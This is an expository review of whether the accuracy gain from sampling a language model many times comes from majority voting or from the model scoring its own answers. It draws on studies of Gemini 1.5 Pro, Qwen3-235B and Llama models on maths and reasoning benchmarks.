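# Majority voting and model self-scoring as sources of the gain from repeated sampling

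## How a vote and a model's own verdict pick one answer from many

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In repeated sampling, a program asks the model the same question many times and uses the outputs to return one answer. On questions with a definite right answer, this answer is usually right more often than a single output would be. The method takes more computing but doesn't require retraining the model.

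The gain from repeated sampling may come from agreement among the outputs, since an answer that several outputs share is more likely to be right. It may also come from the model's own judgment, if the program asks the model to rate each output and returns the highest-rated one. Agreement can raise accuracy even if the model cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, but ratings help only if it can. Testing whether a model recognises better answers than it typically gives therefore requires working out how much of the gain came from each source.

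### Selecting from a pool

The pool is the set of N outputs that a model produces for one question. Single-sample accuracy, often written pass@1, is the chance that one randomly drawn output is correct. A program that picks from the pool at random has the same accuracy, however large the pool, because its pick is still one random output from the model.

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions with at least one correct output in the pool. If the model answers question x correctly with probability $p_x$ and the draws are independent, the pool for that question contains a correct output with probability

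$$1-(1-p_x)^N$$

and coverage is the average of this quantity over all questions. A question that the model gets right one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one correct output among ten, and a 97% chance among sixteen. No method that only selects can do better than coverage.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that coverage kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Software comes with tests, so a program can find the attempt that works, and higher coverage directly improves performance. Most questions have no such check, so they need another rule for choosing an answer.

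The plainest rule is the majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it under the name self-consistency. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 outputs per question, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers. If $a_i$ is the final answer of the i-th output, the vote returns

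$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, a plurality is enough.

In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Sampled outputs reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways. Across GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

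That baseline is greedy decoding, which can score higher than a single random sample. On AQuA, another set of mathematical word problems, the smaller model UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and about 19.7% with one random sample. The measured gain from voting therefore depends on which of the two a paper uses as its baseline.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends the idea of agreement to outputs that rarely match word for word, such as translations. It returns the output with the highest average similarity to the rest of the pool:

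$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y_i,y_j)$$

The utility metric u measures how similar two outputs are. Ideally, the rule would find the output with the smallest expected error over everything the model could write. No program can list all of those outputs, so the pool serves as a sample of them.

The majority vote is a special case, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues showed in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023). Let the utility metric equal 1 when two outputs give the same final answer and 0 when they do not. The average for output $y_i$ is then

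$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a_j]=\frac{\text{number of outputs that answer }a_i}{N}$$

which is largest for the most frequent answer. Both rules are consensus methods: the choice depends on how the outputs relate to one another and on nothing else. The metric matters when one solution can take many forms. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, point out that two programs with different variable names may implement the same algorithm, yet an exact vote counts them as rivals.

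Selection by verdict works differently. It gives each output a score $s(x,y_i)$ and returns the output with the highest one, a procedure known as best-of-N:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\; s(x,y_i)$$

A verdict is a model's assessment of whether an output is correct or good. It can be a grade with a written justification, a yes or no, or a preference between two outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) turned yes-or-no verdicts into scores by using the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked to judge an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2024) includes a knockout tournament based on preferences, in which a model compares outputs two at a time.

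In self-scoring, the verdicts come from the same model that wrote the pool, with no further training as a judge. A trained verifier, a model fine-tuned on labelled examples of good and bad outputs, fits the same formula. But its verdicts draw on those labels, so a gain from it is little evidence of what the original model could judge unaided.

### Why a vote needs no judgment

If a loaded die shows the right answer on 40% of rolls and each of three wrong answers on 20%, the most common answer in a thousand rolls is almost certain to be right. This works without any judgment of which answer is correct, because repeated rolls show which answer the die is most likely to land on.

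A vote among a model's outputs does the same with the model's answer distribution. Many lines of reasoning can lead to one final answer, and Arzhantsev and colleagues write the total probability of an answer as a sum over all of them:

$$m(a\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z,a\mid x)$$

Here z is a reasoning trace and $\pi$ the probability that the model produces that trace together with the answer. The share of votes for an answer is an estimate of m, and the estimate sharpens quickly. Suppose the most probable answer leads each rival by a margin of at least γ, and there are k possible answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof that N votes return that answer with probability at least

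$$1-(k-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. With enough samples, the vote returns the most probable answer every time, so it succeeds exactly when that answer is correct, and further samples do not change the result. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) has an early theorem showing that voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the distribution the model has learned.

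*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examines the remaining questions. When the most common answer is wrong but the correct one has some probability, coverage rises towards 1 as the pool grows, while the vote's accuracy falls to 0 because extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Their measurements show how far coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can exceed the accuracy of majority voting. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a single-sample accuracy of 77%. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage reaches 100%, but voting accuracy levels off at 87%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a single-sample accuracy of about 27%. Voting raises this to 45% by about 64 samples, and more samples barely improve it, although coverage reaches 88% at 256 samples.

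In the second case, the right answer often won with only a plurality of the votes. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems it usually got wrong. On those problems, its wrong answers were scattered enough that no single one got as many votes as the right answer.

The leading answer often emerges early, so a few samples give most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) describes a method that stops sampling once the leading answer is statistically unlikely to be overtaken. On MATH-500 with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples under this method matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched that of a fixed hundred.

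Accuracy does not always rise steadily before it plateaus. Liu (2026) analyses this for questions with two possible answers in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*. More votes raise accuracy on questions where the correct answer has a probability above one half and lower it where the probability is below one half. The effect lasts longest on questions close to one half. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of questions have a success probability of 0.8 and 40% have a probability of 0.3. One vote gives 60% accuracy, three give 62.4% and five give 63.0%. With more votes, accuracy falls back towards 60%, because the questions at 0.8 have already made most of their gain while those at 0.3, which are closer to one half, are still losing accuracy.

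*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the output chosen by MBR decoding can fall short of the best possible output, under certain assumptions about the utility metric. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Another part measures the distance between the model's distribution and the distribution of human outputs, and more samples do not reduce it.

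### What only a verdict can reveal

When a vote over many samples is right, the correct answer was already the model's most common one. The model's typical output therefore contained the knowledge, even though any single draw had a fair chance of giving a different answer. To pick a correct answer that the model gives only rarely, a selector needs information beyond how often each answer appears. The model's own verdicts on its answers may supply that information. If they do, the model can recognise a correct answer that it seldom produces, and its typical output understates what it knows.

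A model whose verdicts on its own outputs are reliable could learn from them without human labels. Gekhman and colleagues also raise the safety concern that knowledge absent from a model's outputs might surface unexpectedly.

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of whether the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs could separate good ones from bad. They weighted each vote by the probability PaLM-540B had assigned to the whole output, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The weights were nearly equal, and the researchers concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions.

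Another variant in the same experiment nearly removed the effect of agreement by dividing each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which left only the average probability of the outputs behind it. Accuracy dropped to 22.1%, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. When Wang and colleagues had an early GPT-3 model return its most probable sampled output, accuracy improved much less than with voting. These experiments rule out scoring answers by how probable their text is, but they don't test a model's own verdict, because neither model was asked whether its outputs were right.

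Later work gives reason to expect more from a model's own verdicts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. In all four model families, the ability to verify facts came first, and for part of training models did so well above chance while almost never producing the facts themselves. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which were used to represent facts that are written about a lot or a little.

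Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual questions from computational problems, where checking a solution can take less work than finding it, and from aesthetic ones, where a model may prefer writing that is better than it can produce. They also found that after further training replaced an old fact with a new one, models stated the new answer but still confirmed both. When a model confirms two competing answers, its verdicts can't be used to choose between them.

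Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, across all such pairs of answers to the question. This measures within-question discrimination, and chance is 50%. It is easier to do well on than best-of-N, where a correct output has to outrank every incorrect output in the pool.

Researchers compared two ways of scoring answers from three open models, one using the models' visible probabilities and the other using a simple classifier that reads their internal activations. The classifier ranked answers better, by a relative average of 40%. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. But the researchers had trained the classifier on labelled answers, so the result shows that the information is present inside the model, not whether the model's own verdicts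 would express it.

The advantage of selecting an answer over simply generating one is usually called the generation–verification gap, and the way it is measured can make it hard to separate the gain from voting from the gain from self-scoring. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares the output a model selects from N of its own with a single draw. *Mind the Gap* subtracts the accuracy of a model's unfiltered outputs from the accuracy of those that survive its own filtering. In both, the baseline amounts to a random pick from the pool. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) classes majority voting as a "verifier-free" method, while *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats the vote as a verifier, so a gain from voting counts as a generation–verification gap. A small invented test shows how the choice of baseline matters.

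### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, the correct answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. On the other 40, the correct answer has a probability of 20%, one wrong answer has 60%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 20%. The model samples enough answers to each question that at least one is almost always correct and the majority vote has settled on the most probable answer.

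A random pick is correct on average for 24 questions in the first group and 8 in the second, so single-sample accuracy is 32%. The vote scores 60% because it gets every question in the first group right and none in the second. Suppose the model now scores its own outputs, and the top-scoring output is correct on 45 questions in the first group and 20 in the second.

| Correct answers | Random pick | Majority vote | Self-scoring |
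|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, correct answer at 40% | 24 | 60 | 45 |
| 40 questions, correct answer at 20% | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 | 32 | 60 | 65 |

Choosing an answer by the model's own verdicts gained 33 points over picking one at random and 5 points over the majority vote. The vote only requires counting answers, so the 5 points measure what the model's judgment adds beyond counting, while the 33 points measure its full advantage over a blind pick.

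At least one of the two methods, the vote or the self-scorer, picks the right answer on 80 questions, and both do on 45 of those. Even a perfect way of choosing between their two answers would therefore get only 80 right, not the 93 that comes from adding the vote's 28-point gain and the self-scorer's 33-point gain to the starting 32.

The gains from the two methods overlap in the first group of questions. Choosing by the model's own verdicts gains 33 points over a random pick, and 21 of those points come from this group, where the vote gains 36 without judging any answers. The other 12 come from the second group, where a random pick would find 8 correct answers and the vote finds none.

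Some overlap between voting and self-scoring arises because a model's verdict can depend on how often it gives each answer, which is also what a vote counts. Suppose the model checks a candidate by solving the question again and approving the candidate if the new answer matches. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time, it will also approve that answer 60% of the time. With many such checks per candidate, the most probable answer gets the highest approval rate, so the procedure picks the same answer as the vote. It gets 60 answers correct, which is 28 points better than a random pick and no better than the vote. This checker contributes nothing beyond frequency, even though its gain over a random pick is nearly as large as that of the self-scorer in the table.

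Comparing a self-scorer with the vote can also err in the opposite direction, by understating the scorer's ability to tell right from wrong. Suppose a weaker self-scorer is correct on 35 questions of the first group and 20 of the second. Its total of 55 is 5 points below the vote, but it finds the right answer on 20 questions where the vote always fails and a random pick would succeed on only 8. The scorer therefore has some ability to tell right from wrong, even though a user would do better to ignore it and count votes. The questions the vote gets wrong are the most informative here, because agreement among the samples favors a wrong answer on them and so cannot explain a correct choice.

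For this reason it helps to look at what happens to individual questions. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call any replacement of the majority answer by a different one an override. An override that turns a wrong answer into a right one is a rescue, and one that turns a right answer into a wrong one is a regression. Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy where it was. It follows that

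$$\text{accuracy change}=\frac{\text{rescues}-\text{regressions}}{\text{questions}}$$

In the table, self-scoring makes 20 rescues and 15 regressions, so its gain over the vote is (20 − 15)/100, or 5 points. A random pick, treated as an override of the vote, makes 8 rescues and 36 regressions, so it scores 28 points below the vote.

Ma and Zhang also write the same change as the share of questions on which an override occurs, multiplied by the difference between the fraction of overrides that rescue and the fraction that regress. A net gain of 5 points may therefore come from a selector that rarely overrides the vote and is nearly always right when it does, or from one that changes dozens of answers and breaks almost as many as it fixes. The selector here is of the second kind, with at least 35 overrides for a net gain of five questions.

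The identity also shows why it is harder for verdicts to improve on the vote as the vote gets more accurate. A rescue requires a wrong majority answer and, for any method that only selects, a correct output in the pool. When the vote is right on 90 questions out of 100, at most ten rescues are possible. The self-scorer in the example overturns a quarter of the correct majority answers. At that rate it would lose 22 or 23 of the 90, more than twice the most it could gain.

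## Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing among 200 answers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) makes the strongest published case that a model's checks of its own answers can add to the gain from voting. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024 version) answered each question 200 times and then checked its answers at great length. On four sets of mathematics and logic questions, this self-scoring got more answers right than a majority vote over 200 samples. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind the models of 2026, so its absolute scores matter less here than the gap between the two methods.

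### From 200 samples to one answer

The model writes 200 solutions, then checks each one up to 50 times. Each check is a separate conversation that ends in a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct, and the solution's score is the average of these verdicts. If one solution scores more than 0.05 above all the others, the program returns it.

When several solutions score within 0.05 of the top score, the model compares them in pairs. It finds where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each point. It repeats every comparison 100 times, and the program returns the solution that wins the most pairings. In practice, the researchers ran this step when the three best solutions were within that margin and disagreed on the final answer.

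Each check prompts the model to rewrite the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, giving it the benefit of the doubt at this stage. The model then goes through the rewritten version sentence by sentence and lists suspicious claims. It tries to prove each claim, tries to prove a corrected version, and works out whether the correction would change the final answer. An error counts as fatal if it changes the answer or invalidates the approach.

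To reduce computation on the three larger question sets, the researchers began with ten checks per solution and dropped those that scored below 0.2. They also kept at most 15 solutions for any one final answer. This cap limits an advantage that common answers have even under self-scoring. An answer shared by 120 solutions has 120 chances to get a high score by luck, while an answer with one solution has only one.

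### How much of the gain a vote reaches

The AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and the researchers used the 15 problems from one 2024 exam. LiveBench is a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of models' training data. Its reasoning questions are logic puzzles. The table shows how many questions were answered correctly, and its fifth column shows how many had at least one correct answer among the 200 samples.

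| Question set | Single sample | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Correct answer in pool | Vote's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 43% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 83% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 45% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 35% |

The last column shows the gain from majority voting over a single sample as a fraction of the gain from self-scoring. On the AIME, for example, majority voting solves three more problems than a single sample and self-scoring solves seven more, so the fraction is 3/7.

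Voting's share of the gain is highest on MATH because a single sample is already right 85% of the time there. The correct answer is usually the most common one, so a vote removes most of the occasional errors. Voting still gets 40 questions wrong, and the pool contains a correct solution to 35 of them. Self-scoring gains a net seven questions over voting, a fifth of those 35. On the AIME, voting misses seven problems that have a correct solution in the pool, and self-scoring gains a net four, more than half of the seven.

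On LiveBench Reasoning, at least one of the 200 answers is correct for 137 of 140 questions, but the vote picks a correct answer for only 75. This gap overstates how many questions the model can solve but the vote gets wrong, because some of the correct answers are guesses. One type of puzzle describes people who always lie or always tell the truth and asks for three yes-or-no answers. That allows only eight possible replies, so 200 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. High coverage on these puzzles is therefore not evidence that the model can solve them. Self-scoring still has to pick the right reply out of the eight, and it did so on 45 of the 49 puzzles, compared with 37 for the vote.

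Voting did slightly better than self-scoring in one category of LiveBench Math, the olympiad questions, with 11 of 44 right against 10. These questions show a proof with the formulas removed and ask for a list of numbers giving the order in which to put them back. A solution of this kind does not fit the theorem-and-lemma format that the checking prompts require.

### One correct solution among 200

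Problem 11 of the AIME paper shows what a verdict can do that a count cannot. It asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy

$$a+b+c=300,\qquad a^2b+a^2c+b^2a+b^2c+c^2a+c^2b=6{,}000{,}000$$

The two conditions together are equivalent to

$$a+b+c=300,\qquad (100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=0$$

so at least one of the numbers must be 100 and the other two must add up to 200. There are 201 ways to do this for each of the three positions, and the triple (100, 100, 100) appears in all three lists, which leaves 603 − 2 = 601.

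Of Gemini's 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so the majority vote returned 1. In the checks, the solution that reached 601 scored 0.98. The highest-scoring wrong answer was 6, at 0.76, and the answer 1 scored no more than 0.36.

These scores cannot reflect how often the model reaches each answer. If it had checked each solution by solving the problem again and comparing answers, 1 would have scored about 0.62 and 601 close to zero. Refuting the answer 1 is also much easier than counting all the triples. Someone who notices only that (100, 100, 100) works will answer 1, and one other triple, such as (0, 100, 200), is enough to show that this is wrong.

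### Why the vote stalls while self-scoring improves

Zhao and colleagues also ran the vote with 1,000 samples. It got 3 questions right on the AIME, 460 on MATH, 120 on LiveBench Math and 73 on LiveBench Reasoning, almost the same as with 200 samples. On the AIME, accuracy was the same at 50 samples as at 10,000. The vote had converged on the model's most probable answers. Self-scoring was still improving at 200 samples on the AIME and LiveBench Reasoning.

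Part of that improvement comes from higher coverage. But a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions, any of which might get a high score by mistake. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at questions whose pool contained at least one correct answer. Accuracy on those questions rose as the pool grew, although the researchers had expected it to fall. They named this effect implicit scaling.

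"Sample, Scrutinize and Scale" attributes the benefit of more samples to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some justify every step, while others reach the right answer with gaps or small errors that make a checker doubt them. More samples raise the chance that the pool contains a correct solution that is easy to check.

Suppose that 5% of a model's solutions to a question are correct, and that one in five of those is argued so clearly that it outscores every wrong solution. The other correct solutions never get the top score. A pool of 20 samples contains a correct solution 64% of the time and a clearly argued correct one 18% of the time, so self-scoring succeeds in 28% of the pools that contain a correct solution. With 200 samples, practically every pool contains a correct solution and 87% contain a clearly argued one, so self-scoring succeeds about 87% of the time. The success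 rate triples even though the model scores each solution exactly as before.

The same effect can make selection worse, because a larger pool is also more likely to include a wrong solution that looks flawless. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports such a case for two 7-billion-parameter models and verifiers trained for the purpose. Search guided by these verifiers beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few, but it lost its lead as they increased and finally did worse. Implicit scaling therefore depends on whether right or wrong solutions get the highest scores.

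The evidence for it in Gemini is also incomplete. The curves leave out every question that the vote over 200 samples gets right, so they can show self-scoring correcting the vote's wrong answers but not replacing its right ones. Each point averages 20 random draws, but all the draws come from the same run of 200 solutions.

### How much the prompts contribute

The pairwise comparisons help more on some question sets than on others. Without them, self-scoring gets 7 AIME problems right instead of 8, and 94 LiveBench Reasoning questions instead of 97. On LiveBench Math it drops from 135 to 125, which removes more than half of its lead over the vote. On MATH it drops from 467 to 457, three below the vote. The model scored MATH solutions too leniently, and its three best-scoring solutions averaged nearly 0.9, so the scores barely distinguished them. Comparing two solutions helps because the model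 can look for an error where they disagree, and models are better at recognising an error in a known place than at finding one.

Self-scoring without comparisons did better than the majority vote in a smaller trial on 100 MATH training questions, with 20 samples and 20 checks each. At four settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, the vote got between 73 and 76 questions right and self-scoring got between 79 and 82.

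Rewriting the solution before checking it made a smaller difference. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 1,080 solutions to hard MATH questions and 120 solutions to 2023 AIME problems. With rewriting and 20 checks per solution, the model rejected 14% of correct MATH solutions and accepted 17% of incorrect ones. Without rewriting, the figures were 16% and 18%. On the AIME solutions, both error rates were 7% with rewriting, compared with 11% and 12% without it, but these solutions came from only six problems.

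Plain prompts gave much worse results on a test that the researchers built from material left over from their search. Each entry pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, and the prompt only asks the model to judge carefully. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions but recognised only 31% of the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6% and recognised 22.5%. When shown both solutions, GPT-4o picked the right one 43% of the time and Claude 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority of five verdicts lowered GPT-4o's figure to 35%, because repetition averages out random mistakes and reinforces systematic ones.

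These entries are unusually hard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was not tested on them, so the figures don't measure how much its verdicts depended on the prompts. Models trained to reason at length did far better even with plain prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right solution 84.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 80%, which suggests that the weakness was largely limited to models without this training.

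The elaborate checking prompts make Gemini's gain harder to interpret. They contain no answers, but they do contain human advice on how to examine a proof, while the prompt for writing solutions had only an instruction to think carefully, step by step. A check on an AIME problem also ran to about 13,000 tokens, while solutions were limited to 8,192. Because the checking prompts call for repairing errors and working out the corrected answer, some of the judging is further problem-solving. The experiment shows that Gemini could recognise better answers than it typically gave when it had more guidance and more room to work, but not whether it would have written better answers under the same conditions.

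### Chance, cost and a smaller model

Every score in the main comparison comes from a single run, and with only 15 AIME problems, chance could affect the results a lot. Even if self-scoring solved every problem the vote solved and four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. The vote's 43% share of the gain is just as uncertain. It would be 33% if the single sample had solved two problems instead of one.

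The evidence for self-scoring over the vote is stronger on LiveBench Reasoning than on MATH. The pool contains a correct answer to 62 LiveBench questions that the vote gets wrong, so self-scoring's net gain of 22 means it corrected at most 62 of the vote's errors and lost at most 40 of its correct answers. Even in that least favourable case, a gain this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The lead of seven questions on MATH could easily be luck if self-scoring also lost a fair number of the vote's correct answers, and the published totals do not show how many it lost.

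The method is also expensive. With 200 solutions and 50 checks each, one AIME problem takes 10,000 checking conversations and about 130 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at $650 per question at the prices of the time, or about $200 with the preliminary filter. A vote needs only the 200 solutions, so it takes far less computing. A larger budget would not have helped the vote, at least on the AIME, where its accuracy was flat up to 10,000 samples.

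Self-scoring's advantage over voting shrank when the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote and checked its own solutions. Flash solved 5 AIME problems with self-scoring and 3 with voting, and 445 MATH questions compared with 440. On LiveBench Reasoning both methods scored 84, so voting alone produced the whole gain. The exception was LiveBench Math, where voting lowered the score from 96 to 92 and self-scoring raised it to 104.

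### The same idea with other models

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reran the method as a baseline, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 100 samples per question on MATH-500 and three sets of questions on science and general knowledge. It also tested a second form of self-scoring, from *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025). This form gives the checker several prompts, each about one aspect of a solution, and returns the solution with the most approvals. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

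| Question set | Single sample | Majority vote | Self-scoring, Zhao and colleagues' method | Self-scoring, aspect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 72.6 |

When Llama judged solutions using the method of Zhao and colleagues, the selected answers were no better than a random pick from the pool. When the same model judged with the aspect prompts, its selections beat a random pick on all four sets, so it could tell better solutions from worse ones to some degree. Part of the failure to replicate therefore probably lies in how the researchers set up the rerun. They do not state how many checks they ran per solution. With only a few checks, many solutions would tie for the top score, and the choice among them would depend on how well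 the comparisons worked.

Even the better of the two forms did not clearly beat majority voting. It was 0.4 points ahead on GPQA Diamond, level on MMLU College and behind on the other two. So for Llama 3.3 70B, agreement among the samples was at least as good a guide to the correct answer as the model's own judgment.

Lifshitz and colleagues had reported better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator. With 16 samples, the solution the checkers approved most often was right on 72.7% of MATH questions, against 70.3% for majority voting, and on 49% of GPQA questions, against 45%. The checkers included Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers selected the prompts for each subject using labelled questions. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge answers by itself.

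Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, used the same version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as Zhao and colleagues, on some of the same benchmarks. In their method, the model checks each solution and corrects the ones it rejects, and the final answer is chosen by a vote over the results. Across several models and tasks, the method improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over the alternatives. However, correction can add new answers, so the improvement does not come from selection alone.

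*When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), a broader comparison, reports little gain from self-verification on any of its tasks. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and a checker from a different model family was often more useful. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other families. A model that favours its own reasoning will approve its most common mistakes, which majority voting also gets wrong. On Problem 11, however, Gemini rejected the answer it gave most often.

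Models differ much in how well they verify their own answers, and size does not reliably predict this ability. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026), self-verification improved between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, but a DeepSeek model with about 7 billion parameters was not as reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's self-scoring beat majority voting, but this is therefore weak evidence that another model's would.

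## Qwen3-235B scoring its own twelve candidates

Majority voting worked better than self-scoring for choosing among answers from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had the model answer each question 12 times and compared several ways of picking one of the 12 answers. Having the model score its own answers did worse than majority voting on five of the seven question sets, tied on one, and got one more question right on the last. Liu takes the result as evidence that "a model cannot adjudicate its own outputs", but the experiment supports a narrower claim because it tested only one quick way of scoring.

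### The same twelve outputs for every method

Every method in the comparison chose from the same pool of candidates, so none could win because its own samples happened to include more correct answers. The pool can have a large effect on the score. On AIME 2024, a vote among four different models that each answer directly gets 70.0% right. When other models' answers serve only to choose among Qwen's, the score cannot exceed 56.7%, because Qwen's pool contains a correct answer to only 17 of the 30 problems.

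Qwen scored each candidate once, in a separate call that contained the question and that one solution. It was prompted to act as a careful judge, to consider the method, the arithmetic and whether the conclusion followed, and to end with a score from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly correct). The calls ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output. The program returned the candidate with the highest score. With 12 candidates and 11 whole-number scores, at least two candidates always share a score, but Liu gives no rule for breaking ties for the highest score.

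The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the number of questions in brackets. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The last column shows self-scoring's lead over the vote as a percentage of the gap between the vote and coverage. A perfect selector would get 100%, and a negative figure means that self-scoring was less accurate than the vote.

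| Question set | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Agreement among several models | Coverage | Headroom captured by self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | −33% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | −59% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | −23% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | −36% |
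| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 2% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 | −67% |

The AIME results are weak evidence by themselves. The 6.7-point gap on AIME 2024 is two problems, and Liu's 95% intervals overlap, at 20% to 53% for the vote and 13% to 47% for self-scoring. The larger sets are stronger evidence. Self-scoring got 10 fewer questions right than the vote on MATH-500, 22 fewer on OlympiadBench and 14 fewer on GPQA.

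Liu tests whether the several-model method beats the other two, but not whether the vote beats self-scoring. The totals allow a rough check. Over all seven sets, self-scoring got 57 or 58 fewer questions right than the vote, out of 3,751. A deficit of this size would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, even if self-scoring corrected every vote error for which the pool contained a right answer, and so replaced correspondingly more right answers with wrong ones.

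Liu then repeated the comparison using DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese open model, to write and score the candidates. Self-scoring matched the vote on both AIME sets, at 63.3% and 53.3%, and was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower on the other five. The largest gaps were on GPQA (25.3% against 28.8%) and MATH-500 (91.0% against 94.4%).

### Whether the scores beat a random pick

A self-scorer that loses to the vote may still beat a random pick, but Liu doesn't report single-sample accuracy. A vote over two samples is a good substitute because it has the same expected accuracy as one sample. If the two answers agree, the vote returns that answer, and if they differ, the program has to pick one blindly.

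Liu's appendix on costs gives the vote's accuracy at a budget of about two samples, which is roughly the accuracy of a random pick, for two of the sets. On MATH-500 it is 91.8%, close to the 91.2% that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for the model without its long-reasoning mode. Self-scoring reached 93.2%, 1.4 points above a random pick, while the full vote was 3.4 points above. On GSM8K the two-sample figure is 96.1%, and self-scoring did not improve on it, at 95.9%.

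The other sets give only indirect evidence. In the technical report, the model averages 32.4% over the two AIME sets, and self-scoring averaged 31.7% in Liu's experiment. On OlympiadBench and GPQA, self-scoring over 12 candidates did worse than a vote over the first four, which got 64.4% and 28.3% respectively. Overall, selecting by one quick score per candidate did little better than choosing at random, with a small gain on MATH-500.

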